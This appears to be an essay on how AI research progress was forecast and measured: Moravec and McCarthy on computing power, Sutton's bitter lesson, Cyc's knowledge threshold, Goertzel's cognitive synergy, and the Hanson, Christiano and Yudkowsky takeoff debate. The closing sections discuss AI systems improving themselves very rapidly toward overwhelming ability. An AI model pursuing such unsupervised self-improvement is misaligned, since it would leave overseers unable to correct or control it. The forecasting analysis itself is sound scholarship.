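| Mid-1970s | 1 trillion | A million linked chips after a ten-year effort costing a few billion dollars |
| End of the 1970s | No new figure | A supercomputer in about 20 years, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
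| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose a hundredfold, and a factor of ten of that came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, as it had up to 1976, a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by only ten years. Cutting the budget from a million dollars to a thousand moves it by fifteen years. Moravec's early predictions were wrong largely because he expected someone to pay for a very large machine.

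By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, which was Moravec's mid-1980s estimate for a brain, but none of them produced general AI. Moravec points out that robotics researchers could not use them. He had predicted this in 1998, asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available, and concluding that "AI research must wait" until computing power became affordable. People who think general AI needs a missing idea can explain the lack of results more simply, by saying that nobody knew what to run on the supercomputers to produce it.

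### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy thought the field was short of ideas and doubted that even a billion times the processing power would be enough. According to Moravec, McCarthy joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy wrote that it was "simply false" that people already had brute-force solutions to most AI problems.

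McCarthy supported this with Moravec's own figures. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 could do everything the brain does to a single image in about two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If Moravec knew a brute-force method of seeing, he could start the program one evening and have it describe a photograph the next morning. McCarthy concluded that it should be possible to demonstrate such a method.

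This is the best argument in the exchange, because it separates how fast a program runs from whether anybody knows how to write it. Moravec had two possible answers. One is that nobody writes such a program correctly the first time, and if it takes two days to process a picture, a researcher gets fewer than 200 attempts a year. The other is that some methods cannot work from a single picture. A program that learns to see from a million labelled photographs has to process all of them, which would take a PDP-10 about 5,000 years on McCarthy's figures.

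Waiting is clearly right in some cases. Suppose a calculation would take 50 years on today's computer, and computers become ten times faster every five years. Someone who waits five years and buys a new machine will finish in ten years in total, 40 years before someone who starts now. But the example assumes that both people already know which calculation to run. If finding that out takes 30 years of research, people who stop work until the machines arrive will finish later than those who carry on.

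Moravec and McCarthy therefore disagreed about which input was scarce and where new ideas come from. McCarthy wanted theoretical breakthroughs, which a person might make with pencil and paper. Moravec expected good ideas to emerge from experiments on fast machines, which would make the lack of computing power one cause of the lack of ideas. If he was right, funding theorists without giving them fast computers would have produced little theory.

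### The comparison with flight

Moravec compared AI's need for computing power to an aircraft's need for engine power. Birds had shown that flight was possible, as animals show that intelligence is, but flight was "heartbreakingly difficult" without enough power for the weight. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. He concluded that designers should get a crude aeroplane into the air and refine the aerodynamics afterwards.

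The Wright brothers worked in almost the opposite order. From 1900 to 1902 they flew gliders at Kitty Hawk. The first two produced much less lift than the brothers expected from published tables, so in late 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 model wings. Their 1902 glider had a movable rudder and wings that the pilot could twist, and they learned to balance and steer it in hundreds of glides. They turned to the engine only after that, and their mechanic built it in about six weeks. It gave roughly 12 horsepower, and they flew with it in December 1903.

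Moravec cites the steam-powered aircraft of Samuel Langley, a rival of the Wrights, as an example of what happens without enough power, but Langley's unmanned steam models flew more than half a mile in 1896. His piloted machine of 1903 had a petrol engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights'. Nobody had learned to fly the machine, and it fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, the second nine days before the Wrights succeeded.

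Moravec was still partly right. George Cayley worked out the basic layout of an aeroplane about a century before the Wrights flew, but no engine of his time was light enough for sustained flight, however well he understood control. Powered flight needed both a light engine and control, and the work on control was real progress toward it even though none of the gliders could fly under its own power. The Wrights' work also supports Moravec's preference for experiment over theory, since they found good wings by testing them.

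They could work on control separately because gravity powered the glides, and each glide showed them whether they were improving. The nearest equivalent in AI is McCarthy's two-day photograph, where extra time makes up for the computer's lack of speed. Researchers could have tested a way of analysing still pictures like this. But extra time would not have helped test a robot that must react to a moving car, or a program that must learn from a great many examples, so researchers working on those problems in 1976 had no comparable way to tell whether they were improving.

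### Sutton's bitter lesson

Forty years after this exchange, there was much more evidence about what happens when enough computing power becomes available. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computing power are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He means search and learning.

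He thinks researchers overlook this because a project lasts only a few years, and their computers barely become more powerful in that time. During the project, building in what people know about a problem is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it performs better.

Sutton gives four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when a machine that relied on massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, though there the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human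 vocal tract. Programs that learn from huge collections of recordings later did better still. In vision, researchers once looked for edges and simple solid shapes. They now use neural networks instead, which are older than many of the methods they replaced.

Sutton's essay combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that methods able to use more computing power perform best in the long run. His four cases support it well, although he chose them himself and they are all narrow tasks. The second is that building in human knowledge holds the field back. He calls this work "a colossal waste" of researchers' time, which is close to calling it fruitless.

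Sutton's evidence for the harsher claim is weaker. He admits that the two approaches need not conflict, but says they do in practice, because time spent on one is time lost to the other and people become attached to their methods. He adds that built-in knowledge tends to make programs too complicated to benefit from more computing. But the winning programs in his own cases contained some human knowledge. Moravec reports that Deep Blue's builders gave it a large store of openings and endings and tuned its scoring of positions with grandmasters' help. Neural networks for vision use convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in a picture. Their designers built that in because they knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. Still, the cases show that people usually build in too much knowledge.

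The lesson also explains why visible results can mislead a funder. Suppose a program built on expert knowledge scores 60 on a test and gains one point each time computing power rises tenfold, while a plain search program scores 30 and gains ten points. The search program catches up after a little more than three tenfold increases. If each increase takes five years, the expert program scores higher for about seventeen years before it falls behind.

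None of this implies that researchers should have waited for faster computers, since somebody had to invent the methods that later made use of them. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton describes AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, as largely a scaled-up TD-Gammon with an innovation in how it searched. TD-Gammon was a much earlier program that learned backgammon by reinforcement. It helped lead to AlphaGo in a way that much of the work on encoding Go players' knowledge apparently did not. On Sutton's account, early research is worth doing if it produces methods that improve as computers do.

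### Sutton on language models

Companies have often cited the essay as a reason to train ever larger language models. When Patel raised this with Sutton in 2025, Sutton was doubtful. He said that language models use enormous amounts of computing and that their success with language had surprised him. But they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from text people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the mistake he described in 2019.

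Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, perhaps because people get locked into their approach. He is relying on history for this claim, and later in the interview he called the bitter lesson an observation about one seventy-year period that need not apply to the next seventy years. Patel raised the serious objection that language models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training by reinforcement. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning by calculation, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

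In an interview for IBM's *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, Sutton has also said that more computing helps but is not the central ingredient of intelligence. In July 2026 he left the start-up Keen Technologies to found his own laboratory, Oak Lab. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". He aims to build a system that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

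Rich Sutton, who wrote the best-known argument for computing power, now sounds more like McCarthy than like Moravec. His current view is compatible with that argument, because a method can be the best way to use more computing and still not be good enough. He still sees some value in the work so far. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a summary by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reports his view that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't settle whether the other three-quarters can be added to a language model or will require starting again.

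## Cyc and the threshold of knowledge

Douglas Lenat believed that a program must know a great deal before it can learn much by itself. He therefore spent nearly forty years building human knowledge into programs, which Sutton calls a waste of researchers' time. Moravec had relied on the chip industry to reach his threshold, but Lenat tried to reach his own by estimating how much knowledge a program would need and hiring people to type it in.

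### Thresholds within a single task

In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum started from expert systems, programs that each do one job. They argued that such a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its subject, and they marked three points on a graph of performance against knowledge.

- The *well-formedness threshold* is the least knowledge that allows anyone to state the problem. A program with no way to represent atoms and bonds can't even begin to look for the structure of a molecule.
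- The *competence threshold* is the level of a typical practitioner. Up to this point, each added piece of knowledge is worth more than the one before.
- At the *total expert threshold* the program also handles almost all the rare cases, and further knowledge adds little.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought many useful jobs were narrow enough that a program could do them competently with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules. They thought about as many rules again would take the program most of the way to the total expert level.

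Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford began in the 1960s. It worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of structures it had to consider fell with each kind of knowledge its builders added.

| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
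| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra (the weights of a molecule's fragments) | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance, another measurement | 1 |

After four of the five steps, a chemist would still have faced more than a million candidates, which is hardly more useful than 43 million. But the program had already ruled out 97.5% of the original candidates. This was latent progress, and Dendral's builders could measure it by counting the candidates that remained. The table may exaggerate the importance of the last step, because the size of each drop depends on the order in which the rules were added. If the builders had added the magnetic resonance rules first, those rules might have left many candidates for the others to remove.

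Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that faster hardware could in principle do the same work. A blind search could run 43 million times faster on 43 million processors, perhaps by 1995. But in 1965 a programmer could already ask chemists how they avoided the search and write down the answer.

### Why learning programs ran out of steam

Expert systems failed badly outside their subject. Lenat liked to tell how one of them diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). The program's knowledge covered reddish spots but not the fact that cars don't catch diseases. A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on more general knowledge or on an analogy, and Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program would need to do the same.

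They also explained why a thousand successful expert systems would not amount to a general one. Each had simplified the world to suit its own task. A program that schedules factory machines might treat a milling machine as a single item on a list. If someone drills a hole through the machine's base plate, a person can see that the machine will still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program has no description of the plate, so neither it nor another program connected to it can work this out. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that joining expert systems would require nearly all the everyday knowledge that people share.

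Lenat had tried to avoid typing all this in by building programs that made discoveries. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which ideas were worth exploring. It rediscovered prime numbers and a famous conjecture about them, but then its results became trivial arithmetic. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new heuristics. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a tournament in which players designed fleets for a science-fiction war game, though he removed its bad heuristics each morning and gave himself 60% of the credit. Eurisko too eventually stopped producing interesting results.

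Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that both programs knew too little. They had expected computing time to be the limit, and had hoped the limit would be the need to learn new ways of representing ideas. They compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a blaze.

### The learning curve

From this they drew a graph of how fast a program can acquire knowledge, depending on how much it already has. Typing knowledge in adds it at a fairly constant rate. Learning by reading starts very slowly and speeds up as the program knows more, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Learning by discovery also speeds up, and becomes the only method left once the program knows everything that people know. The crossover is the point where reading becomes faster than typing.

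Suppose a program has *K* facts, its staff type in *h* more each year, and reading adds *r*(*K*) a year. The crossover comes when *r*(*K*) = *h*. For example, suppose the staff add 100,000 facts a year, and reading adds one a year for every hundred the program already has. With a million facts, the program gains 10,000 a year by reading, a tenth of what the staff add. With ten million it gains 100,000, and from then on it learns faster by reading than from its staff.

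Lenat and Feigenbaum placed every program written so far, including AM and Eurisko, at the far left of the graph, where the curve is almost flat. They quoted a colleague, Mark Stefik, who had told them that "much current research in AI is stalled" and would stay so until researchers had enough knowledge to base experiments on. Lenat repeated the point in the WIRED interview *CYC-O* (1994), saying that by about 1983 nearly every subfield of AI was hitting "the same brick wall".

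Lenat and Feigenbaum still saw value in the earlier work. Expert systems had made money, and AM and Eurisko had surprised Lenat, who built them, and led him to look for the input they lacked. He and Feigenbaum thought AI researchers should build large programs that could surprise them, because nobody understood intelligence well enough to work it out on paper. On this account, the early programs helped by showing what to build next, even though they couldn't grow into a general AI.

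However, the flat part of the curve is weak evidence for a steep part, because the two programs would also have stopped learning if the curve never rose. Lenat had given another explanation of AM's success a few years earlier. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a Lisp program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. But a small change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. This suggests the form of the knowledge mattered as well as the amount. Lenat did design a new language for Eurisko's heuristics, and Eurisko still stopped producing new ideas. That gave him some reason to blame a shortage of knowledge, though a different language might have worked.

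### The forecast

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a significant improvement from a knowledge base of under a million frames. A frame is a structured description of one concept, such as water or buying. They expected building the knowledge base to take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade. After perhaps another decade of learning by reading, the program would have knowledge as broad and deep as a human's.

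Three estimates of what people know came out at about a million concepts. An encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, and 30 frames for each makes 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky supposed that people store four new items an hour, which gives 800,000 over the roughly 200,000 hours from birth to age 21.

These estimates describe how much an adult knows, not how much a program must know before it can read. Lenat and Feigenbaum had a weaker argument for the second amount. For a listener to have a 30% chance of knowing what an analogy refers to, the listener should know about 30% of all the concepts people use in analogies. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that 20% to 50% of the million would be enough, but admitted that, for lack of data, they had assumed useful analogies are spread evenly. They called the evidence that anyone could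 finish the programme by 2000 only "suggestive", and proposed to find out by building it.

The staff of Cyc went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, entering mostly what the writer had left unsaid. For example, if a factory uses up coke to turn ore into metal, the metal must be worth more than the coke and the ore. Encyclopedias don't state this, but a reader who didn't know it would misunderstand a great deal about industry.

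### What happened to the dates

By 1991 Lenat expected the crossover in 1994 or 1995, at about ten million facts. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million hand-entered axioms, or statements in logic. Cyc was not yet learning mainly by reading, but this was only weak evidence against the theory. The team had spent half the labour forecast in 1987 and had entered a tenth of the million concepts, when the forecast called for at least a fifth. They had also replaced Cyc's frames with a more expressive logical language around 1990, and had to re-enter much of the knowledge.

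Lenat's later predictions are harder to excuse. Yuxi Liu, who reconstructed the project's history from archives, old talks and deleted web pages, found that in 1995 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself within ten years. In 2001 Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions, and he hoped that volunteers on the internet would bring it to 100 million by 2007. He thought that by 2011 it might know everything humanity knew. In 2015, with 15 million assertions, he said that Cyc was 95% of the way to the point where it could learn by itself.

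A year later Lenat called the project more or less done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports him saying that most of what remained to add was in specialist fields such as finance or cancer medicine. In a paper from 2023, the year he died, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that people still checked every axiom by hand before it went into Cyc.

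Liu puts Cyc's totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is ten times the labour and four times the money forecast in 1987. The assertions can't be compared directly with the million frames in that forecast, because one frame holds many facts.

These totals allow a rough check on whether a crossover happened. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first million axioms took about 12 minutes each, and the whole 30 million took about 8 minutes each. The person-years include programmers and people working for clients, so the time spent on entry was lower. If Cyc had begun to learn mainly by reading, the human time per axiom should have fallen towards zero, but over the whole project it fell by only about a third.

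The financial figures are more favourable. Liu estimates that each assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about $0.70 after 2015. This might mean that Cyc's existing knowledge had started to make new entries easier, or that the company was by then mostly entering clients' business rules, which already existed in writing. Liu adds that many industries achieve a sevenfold saving like this over thirty years through practice.

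### Why the crossover did not come

A defender of Lenat can say that the threshold was higher than he thought. He had suggested in 2001 that a typical person knows about 100 million things, and Cyc never reached a third of that. If the steep part of the curve begins at 100 million, every entry brought Cyc nearer to it, and the work was latent progress that ended too soon. This is possible, but it conflicts with Lenat's later estimate that 15 million assertions were 95% of the way. That estimate puts the threshold just under 16 million, and Cyc went on to nearly double that. If defenders can raise the estimate whenever the program passes it, a funder never has a reason to stop.

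The more damaging possibility is that no amount of hand-entered logic would have taught Cyc to read. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that language researchers had "in a sense" solved the problem of understanding language and only needed to supply far more knowledge about the world. The Cyc team supplied a great deal of it, but reading was still the obstacle in 2023. According to Liu, in 2006 one of the company's systems for translating English into Cyc's language gave correct results about half the time. If Cyc couldn't read because it lacked knowledge, adding so much should have helped more.

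Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had doubted the foundations much earlier. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to a later version of the thresholds paper, he objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions about knowledge to the details of programming, skipping the conceptual work in between. He thought they shared most of the assumptions of the AI logicians they mocked. In his view, a representation's meaning depends partly on its use and circumstances, and an intelligent system takes part in the world it reasons about. By that standard, a printed encyclopedia does not know that water flows downhill, although it contains the sentence, and translating the sentence into logic would not change this.

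If Smith was right, the team could not judge how close they were to their goal by counting axioms. His objection does not by itself prove that Cyc would fail, because a system might learn to read usefully without meeting his standard for understanding. But he identified a gap in the argument. Lenat and Feigenbaum had good evidence that expert systems need knowledge, but much less evidence that everyday understanding consists of the same sort of thing.

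Stephen Wolfram, who founded the company behind Mathematica, took a kinder view of the same outcome. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that had shown the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. On his reading, the work was useful because few researchers now need to spend decades finding out what logic can do by itself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, likewise credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, which matters because a half-hearted attempt would have ruled out much less.

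Others see a useful product that had little to do with general AI. Cyc's company, Cycorp, supported itself for decades by working for government agencies and businesses. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped doctors find patients for studies. A doctor could ask for patients with bacteria after a certain heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why each patient matched. Liu found that the known commercial uses relied on ordinary methods from expert systems and databases, and saw no evidence that Cyc's common sense had given Cycorp an advantage over its competitors. In online accounts that Liu treats as unverified, some former employees wrote that colleagues had hand-coded answers Lenat believed Cyc was deriving by itself.

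The Cleveland work offers some evidence for breadth. Lenat said in 2019 that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions had been in the system before the project began. If that is accurate, knowledge entered for general purposes was useful in heart surgery, as the 1987 paper had predicted. But it doesn't show that Cyc could use its existing knowledge to learn, which it needed to do to pass the crossover.

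### What the team could have measured

Cycorp could have tested a prediction of Lenat's theory in 1995. The team could have made copies of Cyc with a quarter, half and all of its million axioms, given each copy the same newspaper articles on subjects nobody had prepared it for, and counted how many correct new facts each copy extracted per hour of human help.

If the three copies had extracted 2, 4 and 8 facts an hour, reading would have been getting faster as knowledge grew, and the team could have estimated where it would overtake typing. If they had extracted 4, 4 and 4, the extra knowledge would not have sped up reading, and there would have been no reason to expect a crossover at ten million. If they had extracted 4, 6 and 6.5, the gains would have been levelling off, which would have suggested that more of the same knowledge would not be enough.

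Repeating the test in 2005 would have helped to show whether the threshold was far away or didn't exist, because a real rise in the results should have continued as the knowledge base grew. No such test could have guaranteed what would happen at 100 million assertions, but it would have given funders a measured trend to argue about. Instead they had mainly the number of assertions, which reflects how much work the staff had done.

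Cycorp could also have tested the claim that Cyc was only a set of expert systems by removing the general knowledge from an application, leaving the specialist rules, and counting how many of the client's questions it could still answer. If the number hardly fell, the general knowledge was contributing little.

The published results don't show whether Cyc learned faster as its knowledge grew. In 1994 the team reported that Cyc's grammar module could handle about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of *USA Today*, but this doesn't show that Cyc could learn from them. In 2009 researchers enlarged the common-sense knowledge in a research version of Cyc by 30%, using simple programs to suggest facts and Cyc to check them. This is the most encouraging result for Lenat, because existing knowledge helped to filter new knowledge, but it doesn't show that a larger knowledge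 base made the process faster. Marcus and Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do.

### Learning from text without a hand-built base

Lenat and Feigenbaum listed hopes they considered wishful thinking, including "If only our neural net were big enough." Language models are neural networks, and they learned to use text very well without anyone first typing in a million concepts. They usually have no trouble with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, an example the 1987 paper also used.

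This refutes the claim that a program needs a large hand-built base before it can learn much from text. Lenat and Feigenbaum had written that learning would not be an effective way to reach the point where learning accelerates, but in the long run it was. Their claim that typing in knowledge was the fastest method "in the 80s" is more defensible, since researchers then had neither the computers nor the digital text to train anything like a modern language model.

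The success of language models is compatible with a threshold of knowledge. A model trained on a few thousand sentences can do very little, and one trained on a large part of the internet can do a great deal, so something like Lenat's curve may be real even though his method was not the best one. Their success also fits his belief that intelligence needs an enormous amount of knowledge and no elegant secret ingredient. It doesn't prove that Cyc would have failed with 100 million assertions, but it makes that question matter much less, because a funder can now get a program that reads and was built without Cyc's axioms.

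The remaining hope that those axioms were latent progress rests on combining Cyc with other systems. Lenat and Marcus suggested in 2023 that language models could translate English into Cyc's language, giving Cyc the reading ability it lacked, while Cyc supplied reasoning that people could check step by step. In 1995, Lenat had already guessed that most applications would eventually draw on several sources, including Cyc and neural networks, though he wrote that "nobody knows" whether they would need Cyc at all.

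## The view that research accumulates before it shows results

Lenat's defenders can say that Cyc was approaching its threshold even though nobody outside the project could see it. Goertzel and Wigmore argued more generally in 2011 that research can bring general AI closer while the unfinished system still performs badly on every test. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano also think that research accumulates, but they expect results to improve along the way. On Hanson's view, a funder has reason to worry after twenty years of poor results, while Goertzel and Wigmore would consider those results weak evidence of failure.

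### Ten parts

Goertzel's own AI design, OpenCog, combines several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning, and he had found it hard to make them work together. In an example he gave with Wigmore, a system of ten parts does little until nearly all of them are in place, so results could be misleading. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a team takes a year to build each part, and each missing part cuts the system's score by 60%.

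| Parts finished | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 40 |
| 10 | 100 |

After six years the team has done 60% of the work and scores less than 3. The tenth year adds 60 points, more than the first nine years combined, although the team works no harder that year.

With cognitive synergy alone, progress would still be measurable. The score in this example grows by a factor of two and a half every year, which a careful tester would notice. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore also need their assumption that a simple special-purpose program can beat the incomplete system on any single task. They call this "tricky" cognitive synergy, using "tricky" for any property that depends sensitively on the details of how a system is built. They found the assumption plausible because of their work on OpenCog.

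Suppose such a special-purpose program scores 20 on whatever task the tester picks, so that it beats the general system for the first eight years. A funder who compares them in the eighth year sees scores of 20 and 16 and may well choose the special-purpose program, two years before the general system reaches 100. A sound research programme will therefore lose these comparisons until it is nearly complete, so losing them does not show that its approach is wrong.

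The conclusion follows if the assumptions are true, but those assumptions only undermine comparisons with other programs. A tester could still compare the general system's score of 2.6 with its score of 1 a year earlier. But a team under pressure can raise its score by adding a special-purpose program for the test, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell that from real progress.

### Telling a sound programme from a failing one

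If a general AI needs ten parts, a team that has built six of them will get poor results, but so will a team whose six parts will never lead to a general AI. The argument applies equally to both, so it is no reason to trust either team. And if adding the tenth part changes nothing, the builders can say that twelve are needed, just as Lenat's defenders can keep raising the amount of knowledge they say is required.

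Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who commented on Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, thought the position was worse than they did. He thought a system that nearly works might be very different from any system that does, because a slightly better system would often need much more than the slightly different construction its builders hope for. A team with eight of the ten parts may then have to rebuild all eight, so the number of parts it has is a poor measure of the work left. Loosemore proposed staying close to the design of the human mind, because natural selection had already found a range of designs where small changes bring small improvements.

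One answer to the objection is to test each part separately. Another commenter, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, explained why this is hard even with people. Psychologists can reliably establish that a brain-injured patient has trouble planning, but planning draws on many mental processes, and they struggle to tell which ones the injury has damaged. Goertzel replied that AI researchers have an advantage because they can look inside their system, adjust it slightly and watch the effect.

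The builders could also test for synergy between two parts. Suppose a memory system alone solves 5 of 100 problems, a planning system alone solves 5, and the two together solve 30. That would support the claim that the parts work better together, while a joint score of 10 would count against it. But a believer could reply that synergy appears only with eight parts, so the test is fair only if the builders have said in advance what each new part should add. If they predict that the seventh part will raise the score from 2.6 to 6.4 and the score stays at 2.6, they learn three years before the tenth part is due that their prediction was wrong.

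Goertzel accepts that progress can be measurable in this way within one approach, for people who already have some confidence in it. He finds it hard to devise a test that requires neither trust in the theory nor knowledge of how the system works internally. Dendral's builders didn't have this difficulty, because every chemist agreed that one structure was correct and the others had to be ruled out.

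A second answer is to test systems on many tasks. Russell Wallace argued on an AGI mailing list that a single test was of little use for something that is general by definition. Goertzel replied that a collection of special-purpose programs would beat a half-built general system on a collection of tasks too, and that which system came first would depend on how the tasks were weighted. He thought it would be better to give the systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn.

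He predicted that even on that test, most systems would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, followed by steady progress. He called this an "AGI Sputnik Moment". The prediction makes his theory testable, because a system that improved gradually on surprise tasks for many years would count against it. But if he is right, a funder will learn almost nothing from the best test he can think of until the system is nearly finished.

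Goertzel now looks too pessimistic about one test a commenter proposed, the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress text. He thought people could make small gains by adjusting existing compression programs and very large gains only with something like a mind, and that there might be nothing useful in between. But compressing text well depends on predicting it well, and language models came out of a long series of improvements in predicting text. People still dispute whether these models are a step toward general AI, but there were many useful advances between a better compressor and a human-like mind.

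Loosemore proposed looking at how a system acquired its skills. A machine that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house would interest him only if it had learned other skills first and then learned that one. Goertzel pointed out that someone could cheat by programming in the finished skill and having the machine reveal it gradually. An examiner could make such cheating harder by choosing what the machine has to learn next, such as making tea one day and dealing with a jammed toaster the next. That would expose a machine with prepared answers, but a half-built system that cannot yet learn would also fail, and the examiner could not tell its failure from any other.

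### Many modest insights

Hanson does not expect progress to stay hidden for so long. In 2008 he debated the arrival of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design could go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. Hanson thought that intelligence comes from many modest insights and inventions, none of which makes most of the difference. He doubted that one team would invent general AI as a separate product at a particular time and place.

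Much ordinary technology fits his view. A modern car is better than one from 1950 because of thousands of changes to engines, tyres, brakes and factories, and the firms that made these changes learned from one another. If minds are like this, AI researchers get closer to general AI whenever they find another useful method, whether or not that is their goal.

To see how this differs from Goertzel's view, suppose general AI needs 1,000 insights and researchers had found 100 by 1965 and 300 by 1985. If each insight is useful on its own, the programs of 1985 should be clearly better than those of 1965 at a wide range of tasks. If the insights are useless until researchers have almost all of them, the programs might perform about the same. Goertzel can therefore accept a long run of poor results more easily than Hanson can. Hanson can point to steady gains in chess and other narrow tasks, but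 his argument then depends on narrow insights adding up to general ones, which Deutsch denies.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson expected the first AIs to be human brains copied into computers, but that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. His claim about modest insights doesn't depend on this forecast, but few people now defend the gradual view in his terms. The best-known later version is in Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds".

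### A slightly worse system first

Christiano observes that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will probably build a slightly less intelligent AI before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent one. He thinks the slightly less intelligent AI would change the world almost as much, so the most powerful systems should arrive in a world that earlier AI has already transformed.

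Christiano made this precise by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This is what he means by a slow arrival, although it would be far faster than any growth in history. His argument does not depend on Hanson's claims about how many parts a mind has, many of which he disagrees with.

Christiano also disagrees with people who, like Deutsch, expect a jump when a program first becomes able to learn or explain anything at all. He argues that if such universality is very useful, designers will want it early and will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it, so the first universal systems should be weak. Yudkowsky calls this "very plausibly true" in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he goes through the essay passage by passage. But he saw no reason why such a system should stay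 weak for years once its builders gave it a hundred times more computing power.

Christiano's argument is about the last few years before very powerful AI. If he is right, a funder should expect visible results shortly before the goal, but his argument would still hold if the previous fifty years had shown nothing. Hanson's view, by contrast, implies that work done in 1975 is valuable, because every insight counts no matter when somebody finds it.

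### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepts that systems with most of a powerful AI's technology will come before it, but he denies that they must have most of its effect. If a powerful AI depends on twenty critical insights, he argues, a system with nineteen of them need not be 95% as intelligent. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before they flew, but none that flew 80% slower.

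His best example is the nuclear chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons in a pile of uranium produces the next, and the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. In the simplest model, a pile that starts with *N* neutrons contains *N* × *kⁿ* after *n* generations. If a pile starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations it has about 45 left with *k* = 0.999 and about 22 billion with *k* = 1.001. The two piles are almost identical, and engineers may need only an hour to turn one into the other.

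Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI systems start to improve themselves. Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the mediocre stage might last a month, or even an hour. A feedback loop dies out if each round of improvement is slightly smaller than the one before, and accelerates if each is slightly larger.

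These examples are evidence against the claim that progress must be visible, but they support the claim that it accumulates. Every layer that workers add to a nuclear pile brings it closer to the critical point, even when the layer produces almost no power. Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go. If so, nearly all of AlphaGo's technology existed before its results did. He also sketches a general AI as a set of parts that chimpanzees already have, such as several kinds of memory and a library of concepts, with some self-reflection added at the end. This is close to Goertzel's ten parts, where the last one makes most of the visible difference.

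### Humans and chimpanzees

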